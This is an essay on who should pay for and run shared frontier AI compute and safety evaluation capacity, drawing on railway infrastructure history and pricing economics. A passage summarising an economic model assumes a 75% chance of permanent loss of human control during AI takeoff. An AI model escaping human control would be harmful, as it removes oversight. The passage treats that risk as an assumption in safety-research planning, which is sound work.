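# Who should pay for and run shared frontier AI compute and evaluation capacity: what European and American railways suggest

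## The rail comparison and what shared AI infrastructure consists of

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train, run and test these models with large amounts of compute, meaning specialised processors and time on them. Only a few companies can pay for computing facilities on the largest scale, as Sitaraman and Pascal noted in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). Academics, government testers and independent auditors who want to know whether a frontier model is safe need some of the same equipment, along with skilled staff and permission to examine the model. Railways raised a similar question about who should pay for and run shared infrastructure, and the United States and Europe settled it differently.

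### How the two railway systems work

US freight railroads own their track, run their own trains on it and fund both from what customers pay them. The six large Class I railroads account for about 67% of a freight network of nearly 134,000 miles and 93% of its revenue, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Freight Rail Facts & Statistics*. The association puts the industry's private investment at about $25 billion a year. Between 2016 and 2025 the railroads put an average of 17% of revenue into capital spending, against roughly 3% for a typical US manufacturer, so a general reluctance to invest cannot explain why they have not electrified their lines. Even in the US, the track owner does not always run the train. About 70% of the miles covered by Amtrak, the national passenger operator, are on track that freight companies own.

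That division is the rule in Europe. An infrastructure manager maintains the track, signals and wires and sells their use to train operators. The European Union's *Directive 2012/34/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), as amended in 2016, defines an infrastructure manager as any body or firm responsible for operating, maintaining and renewing a network, and for helping to develop it as the member state decides. The manager's most sensitive work is deciding which operator gets which train path (the capacity to run one train between two places over a given period) and what the operator pays for it, because an operator that controlled these decisions could shut out its rivals.

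European states keep the decisions independent in several ways. IRG-Rail's *13th Annual Market Monitoring Report* (2025), a survey by the network of European rail regulators, found that in 19 countries the main infrastructure manager was wholly separate from any train operator. In seven countries it belonged to the same holding company as the long-established national operator. In the other five, one firm managed the infrastructure and ran trains, but an independent body took the sensitive decisions. Governments or regional authorities own most infrastructure managers, though private shareholders held a majority in 21 of the 99 surveyed.

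Operators pay a track access charge for running trains. It averaged €5.38 per train-kilometre in 2024, according to IRG-Rail's *14th Annual Market Monitoring Report* (2026). The charge is based on the direct cost, which is the extra cost of running one more train, such as wear on the rails. Some infrastructure managers add a mark-up to recover part of the fixed cost. These charges fall far short of paying for the network. In 2023, 86 managers collected around €19 billion in charges, while 64 managers reported almost €47 billion in outside funding, most of it from state and regional budgets. The regulators warn that the funding data are rough, and the total includes some loans. About two thirds of state funding went on capital expenditure (building or buying assets) and one third on operating expenditure (yearly running costs).

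Electrification means fitting a line with overhead wires and substations so that trains draw power from the grid. *Cost and Benefit Risk Framework for Modern Railway Electrification Options* (Dick, Walthall and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Federal Railroad Administration, lists the other work required: builders must make room for the wires under bridges and in tunnels, the railroad must buy or convert locomotives, and engineers must replace signalling circuits that cannot share the rails with the current returning to the substations. In 1966 the Southern Pacific railroad estimated that the fixed equipment for a 375 km route in Oregon would cost $8.5 million for the wires, $7.8 million for signals and $2.4 million for communications. Signals and communications made up more than half the total.

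US freight trains have run without overhead power since 1981, apart from a few isolated lines. In Europe, overhead wires covered 57% of route length in 2024, ranging from all of Switzerland's network to none of Kosovo's. Electric trains accounted for 77% of traffic in the 19 countries that reported it for 2023, which suggests that European states mostly wired their busier lines.

### The argument in steps

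The Brown Political Review's *US Railroads Lag Behind the World in Railroad Electrification*, an opinion piece in a student magazine, argues that private owners chase short-term profit and will not electrify the track, so the state should take it over, electrify it and charge private companies to run trains on it. The same argument can be applied to AI.

1. A private owner who bears the whole cost of an improvement tends to skip it when much of the benefit goes to other people or comes late.
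2. A state can pay for such an improvement, because it can count benefits to everyone and wait longer for them, and it can recover part of the cost through fees.
3. Infrastructure for AI safety is an improvement of this kind.
4. So states should pay for it and recover part of the cost from users, much as European states do with electrified track.

The claim about private owners combines two different reasons for not investing. The first is that the benefit spills over to others. Dick and colleagues estimated the rate of return, the percentage an investment earns each year, once for the railroad alone and once with the value of cleaner air and lower carbon emissions added. They found that electrifying even lines with fairly little traffic could bring large public benefits, though railroads might need a policy that rewards them for those benefits before they would build. The second reason is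 delay. Swapping locomotives mid-journey is slow and costly, so the savings begin only once the wires cover whole long-distance routes, and fuel prices may have changed by then. A railroad might refuse to invest for that reason even if it stood to keep all the gain.

The distinction matters because a subsidy or an emissions tax deals with spillovers, while a state loan or guarantee deals with delay and risk. Neither requires state ownership. The Brown Political Review also cites a 1980s study that found a 19% pre-tax return on electrifying 29,000 miles of US main line. If railroads could have expected to earn that return themselves, spillovers were not what stopped them, and the reasons Dick and colleagues stress (high initial cost, uncertainty and safer investments elsewhere) explain more of why they didn't electrify.

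The European record shows that states can invest in rail infrastructure, but not that they always will. Kosovo's public network has no electrified lines, and IRG-Rail lists political willingness among the factors that determine how much infrastructure managers spend.

The comparison between railways and AI safety rests on the idea of a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) considers how well AI safety fits that description. At first glance it seems to fit reasonably well. A company that tests its model thoroughly pays for the tests, but much of the benefit goes to people the model might otherwise have harmed, and preventing an accident brings in no revenue. Sitaraman and Pascal argue more generally that AI companies will probably under-invest in public goods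 unless governments offer lucrative contracts for them.

The sharpest reply comes from Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, written from inside the AI infrastructure business. Lockwood points out that worried employees have left AI companies to found more safety-minded ones, and that venture capitalists funded them without government prompting. Private money does go into safety, but the rail comparison is about facilities that outsiders can use, and a new company's internal safety work is of little use to an outside tester.

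### Three kinds of shared infrastructure

"Safety infrastructure" covers at least three things, and the rail comparison fits them unequally.

Of the kinds of shared AI infrastructure, general compute for researchers is the most like railway track. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that was in its pilot phase when Sitaraman and Pascal wrote, connects researchers and teachers to processors, data and training. A body running such a facility can allocate processor hours much as a rail infrastructure manager allocates train paths. A funder's or user's access time is the share of the computer's hours it may claim. Public provision also appeals to people who are wary of regulation. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* lists publicly accessible research infrastructure among the things government should build, while playing down the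 value of telling developers what to do.

Evaluation capacity is the staff, secure facilities, test suites, compute and model access needed to test and audit frontier AI. Staff may well be scarcer than processors. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that government could hire affordable staff drawn by the mission. Lockwood calls this absurd, given what AI companies pay, and expects talent to keep leaving government until it can match them on pay, purpose and working culture. Neither side offers figures, but Lockwood's view is more plausible. If it is right, much of the cost of evaluation capacity is annual salaries, which a one-off capital grant like those used for overhead rail wires would not cover. The source of funding also matters more for evaluation than for rail electrification, because AI companies may have a good deal to fear from test results, while railroads have nothing to fear from overhead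 wires.

Access to the models themselves depends little on money, because frontier companies control their best models. A state could build an excellent testing centre and still have none of those models to test. Outsiders get access when a company agrees or the law requires it. One arrangement is to have an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with working access inside an AI company.

Sitaraman and Pascal want the US government to be able to build its own frontier models, so that public employees and independent researchers can run safety tests on them. Lockwood answers that this would mean competing directly with the largest AI companies in the world, which is "not tractable", and that government should work with them instead. Futurepolis' *So what, kinda like a bridge, but for AI* compares public AI on this scale to a whole second rail network laid beside the existing one, whereas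 governments have more usually filled gaps with things like branch lines to remote places. Cost aside, a public model would not solve the main problem, because tests on it would teach researchers something about frontier models in general but very little about whether the particular model a company is about to release is safe. The nearest railway equivalent to model access is an inspector's right to board somebody else's locomotive, which spending on track does not create.

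### Who pays, who owns and who operates

Arguments about "public" and "private" infrastructure often treat who pays for it, who owns it and who runs it day to day as a single question. Taxpayers, users or the companies being tested may pay, but a second organization may own the equipment and a third may run it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns | Who operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US freight railroad | Freight customers, through the railroad | The railroad | The railroad |
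| Typical European main network | Mostly taxpayers, partly train operators | Usually the state | An infrastructure manager; separate companies or divisions run the trains |
| US military's Joint Common Foundation | Taxpayers | Private cloud provider | Private contractor |
| Fully public AI | Taxpayers | The state | The state |

The Joint Common Foundation, a platform on which the US armed forces build AI models, is the mixed case. When it opened in March 2021, public money paid for it, a commercial cloud supplied the computing, and a contractor developed and ran it. Sitaraman and Pascal count this as a shortcoming because they define a public option as one that is publicly funded, owned and operated. Lockwood regards contracting as the normal and successful approach, citing the supercomputers of the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. These rely heavily on contractors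 and are, in Lockwood's view, the nearest thing the country has to a national AI infrastructure.

In a later paper covering nine countries, Sitaraman and Karun Parek make finer distinctions. The public option is one of four approaches, alongside outsourced provision, networked collaboration and state-corporate fusion, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*. European rail law also allows mixed arrangements. Under a public-private partnership, a company may build or fund a line, or take over an infrastructure manager's functions on it for a fixed period.

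### Railways in earlier AI policy arguments

Others have already compared AI with railways, though for a different purpose. In late 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a government guarantee to help finance AI computing infrastructure, then softened the remark after criticism. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares her suggestion with federal support for the first US transcontinental railroad. Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, the government gave railroad companies alternate one-mile sections of land along their routes and lent them money for 30 years at low interest. The companies then issued private bonds against the same assets. The government secured low rates for its own freight, but farmers in towns with a single line had no such protection. A short haul could cost them up to twice as much per unit of weight as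 a longer one on a route with competition. Congress created a regulator to stop unfair preference in 1887, 25 years after the subsidies began. Brookings concludes that private infrastructure built with public money must be open to all on fair terms.

The historical comparison is apt, but Brookings gets one piece of the economics wrong. It groups computing capacity with data and algorithms as things that people can share without using them up. That is true of data and algorithms, but only one user can have a given hour on a processor, as with a train path. European rail law calls lines where requests exceed capacity "congested infrastructure". Like those lines, compute under an open-access rule would need a way of deciding who goes first.

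Sitaraman and Pascal, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, borrow a different rule. US law barred railroads from owning companies whose goods travelled on their lines. In the standard example, a railroad that owned a coal mine could refuse or overcharge rival mines. Sitaraman and Pascal would separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers in a similar way. Lockwood objects that coal and railways are each useful without the other, whereas a data centre is worthless without processors and a processor is worthless without a model to run. But this dependence seems to strengthen the case for separation, since the more a model developer depends on somebody's data centre, the more harm the owner can do by favouring its own models. Lockwood makes a stronger point in saying that utilities have to stay near their customers, while AI companies can move abroad. The coal rule also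 plainly applies to safety testing, though neither side discusses this. An evaluator that rents compute from a company whose models it also tests is in much the same position as the independent mine.

Kshirsagar notes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that when the railway, electricity and telecoms booms ended, investors lost money but society kept infrastructure that remained useful. Kshirsagar suspects that the generative AI boom may not leave a similar benefit. A state that pays for overhead wires expects decades of service from them. If processors lose their value much sooner, a state that funded them the same way would have to keep replacing them.

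## What economic theory says about who should pay

Somebody has to buy overhead wires and processors before anyone can use them, though the two wear out at different speeds. Buying them upfront creates a pricing problem that economists have debated since the 1930s, mostly in relation to railways and bridges.

### Why charging direct cost loses money

Suppose a public body owns a shared cluster, a large group of linked processors that researchers and testers book by the hour. Buildings, processors and core staff cost €80 million a year however busy the cluster is. Each extra hour of use adds €2 for electricity and support. This is the direct cost, which economists call marginal cost. Users buy fewer hours as the price rises, according to an illustrative demand curve:

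hours bought (in millions) = 100 − 10 × price in euros

At €2 an hour, users buy 80 million hours and pay €160 million. That covers the direct cost of those hours but none of the €80 million in fixed costs. Attracting more users would not help, because a price equal to the extra cost of each hour leaves nothing for fixed costs.

To break even, the operator has to collect €80 million above direct cost, so (price − 2) × (100 − 10 × price) must equal 80. The lowest price that does this is about €3.17. Users then buy about 68 million hours, 12 million fewer than at €2, and they valued each of those lost hours at more than the €2 it would have cost to supply. Users are about €87 million worse off than at €2, and the funder saves €80 million, so the net loss is about €6.9 million.

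AI services have costs of this shape. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of what companies charge for the use of language models, puts the one-off cost of training a model at between $1 million and $400 million. The cost of serving one more request depends on processors, memory and energy, and it falls as the machines fill up. But the study adds that the supply of hardware sets a hard limit. Suppose the cluster in the example could supply only 60 million hours. Demand would just fill it at a price of €4, and it would earn €120 million above direct cost, more than enough to cover its fixed costs. The loss arises only when there is spare capacity. While processors are scarce, a compute facility may not need a subsidy to cover its fixed costs, and the case for public money has to rest on something else.

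### Hotelling's case for taxes and Coase's reply

The best-known argument for covering the loss from taxes comes from Harold Hotelling's *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938). Building on the work of the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit, Hotelling argued that society gains most when everything sells at marginal cost. Railways, power plants and waterworks should therefore charge no more than marginal cost, and the state should pay their fixed costs out of taxes on incomes, inheritances and the site value of land. Hotelling called the new toll bridges around New York "inefficient reversions" because a toll turns away drivers whose crossing would have cost almost nothing. On this view, the cluster should charge €2 and taxpayers should cover the €80 million.

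To decide whether a project is worth building, Hotelling proposed estimating its benefits in advance, which for a bridge meant studying traffic and the alternative routes. In the example, users who pay €2 an hour get about €320 million of value beyond what they pay, four times the fixed cost, so the state should build the cluster. Hotelling thought it absurd to make users cover the fixed cost merely to prove that a project was worth building.

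The British economist Ronald Coase replied to Hotelling in a 1946 article, later reprinted in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988). Coase imagined customers who live along separate roads leading out from a central market. Each road is served by one carrier, which can load extra goods at no extra cost. Under Hotelling's rule, customers would pay for the goods and taxpayers would pay for the carrier. Coase instead proposed a two-part tariff, in which each customer pays one sum for the carrier and then the market price for each unit. Customers still pay only the direct cost of one more unit, so they don't cut back needlessly, but they also have to decide whether the service is worth its full cost.

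Coase had three objections to paying the carrier from taxes. The first was that people would choose where to live and what to buy as though carriage cost nothing, and the government would have to guess which of them would have paid for it. If governments could make such guesses well, Coase observed, there would be little reason to have prices at all. Planners who never learn whether people would have paid for the last railway will also forecast demand for the next one less accurately. The second was that the policy transfers money from taxpayers in general to users of services with high fixed costs. Hotelling had expected these gains to even out over many public works, but Coase saw no reason why they should. The third was that an income tax discourages work in much the same way as a mark-up discourages use, so the tax brings back some of the waste the subsidy was meant to remove.

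A two-part tariff would suit the cluster well if its users were all alike. With 1,000 identical laboratories, each would pay €80,000 a year plus €2 an hour and still have a net gain of €240,000. No hours would go to waste, and taxpayers would pay nothing. But a laboratory with a tenth of that demand gains only €32,000 from the cluster and would leave rather than pay the €80,000. To keep small laboratories, the operator would have to vary the fee by size or means, which requires information about users that it may not have.

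Coase's argument has a more basic limit. In the roads example, each carrier's cost is incurred for a single customer, whereas the cost of a cluster's building and processors is incurred for everyone who uses them. Coase deliberately set aside such common costs, along with money already spent, and ended the article by naming them as the next questions. His argument therefore refutes the claim that marginal-cost pricing plus taxes is always best, but it doesn't establish that users should pay the fixed cost of a shared facility. Coase also compared tax finance with a single break-even price and found neither clearly better.

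Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, date the marginal cost controversy from 1938 to 1950. Its practical legacy is closer to Coase's position than to Hotelling's. Pittman's *A Note on Non-Discriminatory Access to Railroad Infrastructure* reports that economists now widely accept two-part tariffs, and mark-ups that differ between users, for services with large fixed costs. Pittman warns that if a railway may use neither, the main alternatives are large subsidies or an inefficient price that spreads the full cost over every user.

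### Mark-ups and the cost of raising taxes

If fees cannot raise enough, the operator has to add a mark-up to the hourly price, and it has to decide who pays most of it. Frank Ramsey worked out a rule for taxes in 1927, and the French economist Marcel Boiteux applied it to public monopolies in 1956:

(p − c) / p = k / ε

Here p is the price for one group of users and c is the direct cost. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which that group cuts its use when the price rises by 1%. The number k is the same for every group, and the operator sets it just high enough to raise the money required. Suppose k is 0.1, and the elasticity is 0.5 for companies and 2 for university groups. The mark-up is then 20% of the companies' price and 5% of the universities', so companies pay €2.50 an hour and universities about €2.11. Charging more to the users who cut back least raises the money with the fewest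 lost hours.

The rule also means that users with nowhere else to go pay the most, which many people consider unfair. This problem is worse for safety work. An organisation with a legal duty to test models would have very inelastic demand, so the rule would put the highest mark-up on the use that a safety policy is most meant to protect. The formula counts only users' own gains, so a government that cares about how testing benefits other people has to adjust it.

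Each euro raised in tax discourages some work or trade. A subsidy is worthwhile if the hours of use that a lower price brings back are worth more than this loss. The table makes this comparison for the cluster, measuring losses against a price of €2. Its last column assumes that every hour of use also brings €1 of benefit to people outside the cluster.

| Price per hour | Hours sold | Tax money needed | Loss to users and funder | Loss when outsiders' benefit counts too |
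|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2.00 | 80m | €80m | none | none |
| €2.50 | 75m | €42.5m | €1.25m | €6.25m |
| €3.17 | about 68m | none | about €6.9m | about €18.6m |

Cutting the price from €3.17 to €2 requires €80 million in tax and saves about €6.9 million. The full subsidy is therefore better than the break-even price only if raising a euro of tax wastes less than about 9 cents. Hotelling believed that income taxes do less harm than mark-ups, but Coase pointed out that he gave no reasons for this belief.

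The table also shows that roughly half the subsidy, €42.5 million, recovers €5.6 million of the €6.9 million, or about 13 cents per euro. The first euros of subsidy recover about 21 cents each and the last ones almost nothing. So if raising a euro of tax wastes more than zero but less than 21 cents, a moderate mark-up combined with some tax money does better than a full mark-up or a full subsidy. European track charges have this mixed form, with a base at direct cost and an optional mark-up.

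### Benefits to outsiders and free riding

The case for public money is much stronger in the last column of the table. Arthur Pigou analysed such spillovers in *The Economics of Welfare*. If each hour on the cluster brings outsiders €1, the 12 million hours lost at the break-even price cost them almost €12 million, on top of the €6.9 million. The full subsidy is then worthwhile as long as raising a euro of tax wastes less than about 23 cents.

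The threshold then depends on how many hours have such a benefit. An hour spent on safety tests whose results everyone can read plausibly does. An hour that a start-up spends improving its own product mostly benefits the start-up, which can pay. If only one hour in ten brings outsiders the €1, the threshold falls back to about 10 cents, hardly more than with no outside benefit. In that case, it is cheaper for the state to leave the price alone and buy access time for the users who produce the benefit, which it can do on a computer it does not own.

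AI companies have a reason to pay for shared safety work, since an accident at one would hurt the others, but each also has a reason to free ride, benefiting while others pay. Suppose a shared programme of safety tests costs €80 million a year and is worth €30 million a year to each of four companies. The total benefit is €120 million, but no company would pay for the programme alone. If three share the bill, each pays about €27 million and comes out slightly ahead, while the fourth gets the full €30 million for nothing, so each would rather be the one that holds out. If two hold out, the other two would have to pay €40 million each, more than the programme is worth to them, and it collapses. Countries face the same problem when deciding whether to pay for safety research that everybody can use.

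Free riding is a much smaller problem for computing time than for published test methods and results. An operator can turn away a user who has not paid, as a railway can turn away a train, but published methods and results also help companies that paid nothing towards these.

The amount companies now put into safety research is consistent with free riding but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows the right amount. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put about 6% of its research compute into safety, by the company's own rough labelling of one week in 2026. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord promising to monitor their models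 and submit to independent audits, but they made no commitment on how much compute to give to safety research.

Free riding justifies compulsory contributions more directly than taxpayer funding. In the four-company example, a government could charge each company €20 million, and all four would be better off than without the programme. General taxation becomes necessary only when much of the benefit goes to people a levy can't reach, or when company funding would compromise the work, which is a particular worry when companies pay their examiners.

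### Changed terms after the investment

Investors also hold back when they fear that someone will change the terms once their money is spent, which economists call the hold-up problem. If a laboratory spends a year fitting its software to one company's cluster, and moving elsewhere would cost it €1 million, the cluster's owner can raise the laboratory's bill by nearly €1 million before it leaves. A laboratory that foresees this will avoid depending on the cluster, even if depending on it would produce better research. An outside tester that builds its methods around private access to one AI company's model is even more exposed, because no other supplier can offer that model.

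Governments can do the same thing to private owners. Suppose a company builds the €80 million cluster on the understanding that it may charge €3.17, and the government then caps the price at €2. The owner will keep the cluster running, because €2 still covers the cost of each hour, but it will lose €80 million a year. By Hotelling's reasoning, the cap is efficient, because once the money is spent the efficient price is the direct cost. But the next investor will either stay away or ask for a much higher return.

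Long contracts, independent regulators and having several suppliers all give some protection. According to Gan, Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it needs the machines. This secures supply, but the company has warned investors that it could end up holding infrastructure that no longer suits it. State ownership removes the conflict between investor and government by making them the same party, but users still depend on the next government's budget.

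### How public owners go wrong

Public owners have the opposite weaknesses, and Hotelling's pricing rule makes one of them worse. A cluster that charges only direct cost loses €80 million a year whether it is busy or nearly empty, so no one can tell from its accounts whether building it was a mistake. In the example, the cluster's benefit to users falls below its cost if demand is less than a quarter of the forecast, but an operator charging €2 would see fewer bookings and the same deficit.

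Coase suspected that a British government, having to guess who would have paid, would tend to guess generously and build too much. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) credits him with questioning the assumption that governments are neutral servants of the public, a line of thought that later became the field of public choice economics. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that charges help politicians judge a service's managers and help citizens judge the politicians.

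User charges are an imperfect test, however, because they can reject a cluster that is worth building. If demand is between a quarter and a half of the forecast, the cluster is still worth more to its users than it costs, but no single hourly price would raise the €80 million. A private owner limited to one price would not build it. Hotelling's argument is strongest in this case.

A state can also spend too little or choose badly. Ministers can postpone maintenance or replacement for a year without anyone noticing much, and then do it again. They may put a facility in a favoured region or give access to firms with good political connections. Private owners neglect equipment and favour their friends too, but they lose their own money when they do.

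### Whose computing time pays for extra safety work

A company that wants to do more safety research needs processors as well as money, and until new ones arrive it has to take them from something else. In a paper dated November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled whether the extra compute should come from serving customers or from capability research, which aims to make the models stronger.

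The model has one company with one pool of compute that doubles every six months. The company starts by giving 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At that split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, which Gan calls the takeoff period. The scenario also assumes a 75% chance of a permanent loss of human control along the way. Gan took that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses 25% as a lower case. A regulator then picks the split that minimises the risk, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

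At any moment, the risk per month is

(a + b × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where a is the danger of each month spent at a given level of capability, b is the danger of each further step up, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later risk. Half of the initial rate of learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half rises with the square root of the compute share. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

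Gan's first proposition compares two sources of compute for safety research, capability research and customers, by how much risk a unit from each removes. Either source adds the same compute to safety research, but taking it from capability research also slows capability progress. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the risk at each capability level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the first effect is larger, and a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than one taken from customers. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from customers would remove more risk.

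The second proposition accounts for customers' losses. Taking compute from customers cuts their services at once. Taking it from research makes them wait longer for better models and for the compute that research no longer needs after the takeoff period. The more of that freed compute customers can use immediately, the more they lose from the delay. Taking compute from customers therefore causes the smaller loss if they can use more than about 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period, and taking it from research does if they can use less.

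The other two propositions concern scale and timing. Each further unit customers give up hurts them more than the last, so large safety programmes should draw on research as well. In the baseline, once customers' permitted loss reaches 34.5%, taking compute from research sacrifices less, however much compute customers could use afterwards. Unless safety research quickly becomes more productive as models improve, safety compute should also come early relative to customer use, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the risk still to come. A constant customer-funded share lowers the 75% risk to 57.7%, whereas the best schedule that starts high and tapers off lowers it to 51.0%. Allowing cuts to research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

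The percentages follow from assumed risks, so they are not forecasts. Who should pay also changes within the range of real figures. At the 11.5% limit, if research takes more than about 64% of compute, it should pay regardless of what customers can use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and on that basis Gan concludes that capability research should pay. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below that threshold.

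Gan's model leaves out public funding. It has no prices or taxpayers, and Gan states that it does not address who bears the financial cost. The company in the model has no aims of its own, which rules out free riding, and the total stock of compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. The model does suggest a difficulty for governments, because while processors are scarce, a state that buys hours for safety work takes them from some other use. Gan infers from Anthropic's public statements that the company values a processor hour spent on research above the revenue that hour would earn from customers. If so, Anthropic would probably supply a government by cutting back customers, which on Gan's reading of its accounts is the wrong source. The government would therefore need to agree terms on where the compute comes from as well as pay for it. Gan mentions a tax on AI processors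 to fund safety research, an idea raised by the economist Charles Jones, as one possible link between the two questions.

### When state finance does better

The theory supports state finance under fairly specific conditions. They concern only who pays, not who owns or runs the facility. Tax money tends to do better than private finance when:

- much of the benefit goes to people who are not customers, and the state can tell which uses produce it;
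- the facility has spare capacity, so that a price covering its fixed cost would turn away users who cost little to serve;
- annual fees cannot recover the fixed cost without driving out small users whose work matters;
- the companies that benefit will not share the cost voluntarily, and a compulsory levy on them would be impractical or would compromise the work;
- raising the tax wastes less than the lower price saves, which in the cluster example means less than 9 cents in the euro with no outside benefit and less than 23 cents with €1 an hour;
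- the state can keep to its terms, and pay for replacements, for as long as others depend on the facility;
- somebody independent checks afterwards whether the facility was worth its cost, since a price set at direct cost gives no such signal.

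## Investment studies of why US freight railroads did not electrify

The railroads' own investment studies are a way to check whether spillovers explain why the railroads did not electrify. Most studies from the 1960s to the early 1980s counted only the railroad's savings on fuel and locomotive maintenance, leaving out cleaner air and other benefits to outsiders. Dick and colleagues reviewed 59 electrification studies and found that these savings alone often promised a good return, but that the railroads still built almost nothing.

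### Lines that private owners wired

Private companies once electrified US railway lines on a large scale. Harrison (1981), in *An Evaluation of the Costs and Benefits of Railroad Electrification*, reported that before the Second World War the United States had 2,500 electrified route-miles (counting parallel tracks once), a fifth of the world total. Companies electrified tunnels and city terminals to get rid of smoke, and mountain lines to pull heavy trains up steep grades. Sometimes a law forced the decision, as when New York's ban on steam locomotives took effect in 1908.

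The Milwaukee Road electrified some of the hardest mountain country, and by 1919 it ran electric trains over about 645 miles in Montana, Idaho and Washington, in two sections with an unelectrified gap between them. *Choke Point* (Karr 2009) describes how the company dammed rivers for power, mined copper for the wires and fed electricity from braking trains back into the line. The company later fell behind on maintenance as trucks and merged rivals took its business. In 1973 its board voted, against its consultants' advice, to switch to diesel and sell the wires, expecting $10 million for the copper. Copper prices fell and the company got $5 million, while a jump in oil prices made the diesel trains much more expensive to run. It filed for bankruptcy in 1977 and abandoned its track from the Rockies to the Pacific.

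Keeping the wires might not have saved a railroad already in such trouble. But a private owner short of cash may dismantle working infrastructure for scrap, so a state that pays for shared equipment and leaves it privately owned needs terms on its upkeep and disposal.

The United States and Europe diverged after the war, partly for reasons that had little to do with ownership. Harrison noted that European countries had to rebuild their track and structures anyway, and that several had cheap hydroelectric power. North American railroads only had to replace worn-out locomotives, and diesel-electric locomotives let them do that without changing the track.

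Even then, a few private owners went on electrifying lines. In 1969 the American Electric Power Corporation built a 15-mile electric railway to carry coal to one of its power plants in Ohio, and the Navajo power plant in Arizona later got a similar 78-mile line. These owners had two advantages that the large freight railroads lacked. A line that serves one plant has a fairly predictable load, and a power company doesn't have to worry much about what it will pay for electricity.

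### Southern Pacific's sixteen-year wait

Between 1964 and 1974 the Southern Pacific carried out the first major electrification studies by a large US railroad since the Depression. In Oregon, a power company proposed to build and maintain the wires and sell electricity at half the equivalent cost of diesel, and the railroad would buy the locomotives. The plan collapsed when Southern Pacific realised that the low rate applied only outside peak hours, and that at other times the price would include the full cost of the extra generating capacity. Neither side had understood how the other worked. A power company wants its customers to avoid peak hours, but a freight railroad can't easily hold its trains until demand drops.

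A later plan was to electrify the 760 miles from Colton, in southern California, to El Paso, Texas. In 1970 the railroad and a group of power companies put the total cost at $228 million, plus $25 million of other work by the railroad. They estimated a return of 10–15% a year after tax over 35 years. The $228 million was roughly double the $115 million that General Electric had estimated for the same route a year earlier.

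The return looked respectable but would have come slowly. Southern Pacific expected that if the wires were in place by 1974, they would reduce its earnings per share until 1982 and its cumulative cash flow until 1990, 16 years later. These figures suggest that the plan relied heavily on growing savings. Leaving loan payments aside, a project with level savings that took 16 years to recover its cost would return only about 5% a year over 35 years. A return of 10–15% required the savings to grow steeply, so much of the gain depended on forecasts of traffic and fuel prices decades ahead.

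Southern Pacific's answer was a limited partnership called Catenary Associates. The partnership would lease the land beside the track, build the overhead wires and own them until the lease ended, when they would pass to the railroad. It could also put off loan repayments until the savings had grown. The power companies would still have recovered their own investment through the price of electricity, so the arrangement only postponed the railroad's costs. Southern Pacific also had trouble establishing what it would owe if it stopped using the wires early.

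By 1973 Southern Pacific had set its electrification plan aside. It had more urgent needs, and several smaller projects together offered better returns with less risk. A 1974 review found that the traffic forecasts had been too optimistic. The railroad suggested that the government pay for research on the unresolved technical questions so that railroads could estimate costs with more confidence. This was arguably a sensible request, and a much smaller one than public ownership.

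### The Tennessee Valley Authority's offer

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that supplies electricity in Tennessee and parts of neighbouring states, wanted to cut oil use after the 1970s oil crisis. In the late 1970s it offered $100 million each to the Southern Railway and the Louisville and Nashville, which each had a line of about 500 miles between Cincinnati and Atlanta. It hoped that one visible success would persuade other railroads to electrify.

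The proposal separated payment, ownership and operation. A new body, the Railroad Electrification Management Corporation, would build and own the wires and substations. Power companies would build the transmission lines. The railroads would buy electric locomotives, maintain the wires and keep control of train movements. The Authority estimated a return of 15.5–21%, a wide range because future diesel and electricity prices were uncertain. Southern estimated a return of at least 15%.

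Southern still declined to electrify alone, and in 1982 it gave uncertainty over fuel prices as the reason. Its president, Harold Hall, offered instead to "go halves", with the public paying for the wires and the railroad buying the locomotives. This is close to the European division of costs.

The Authority could not afford its half. The budget for both routes was $470 million without locomotives, and the Authority hoped for $200 million from Congress. It had first considered electrifying one line for both railroads to share, but Southern ruled this out because the lines lacked spare capacity and connecting links. According to Dick and colleagues, the $200 million might have come close to electrifying one route, but the Authority divided it between two, and neither was electrified. Both railroads were soon busy with mergers, and the talks ended.

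Traffic later exceeded the planners' assumptions. The Authority based its estimate on 44–50 million gross tons a year, and by 1998 sections of Southern's route carried between 57 and 85 million. But diesel became cheaper through the 1980s, which weakened the case for electrification, as Southern had feared.

### Conrail and the federal loan guarantee

Private ownership does not easily explain why Conrail rejected electrification, because the federal government had created the company out of bankrupt railroads and still owned most of it at the time. The railroad had inherited 233 electrified route-miles and considered adding 342 more in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Its study estimated an 18.1% return over 29 years and a payback period of almost ten years.

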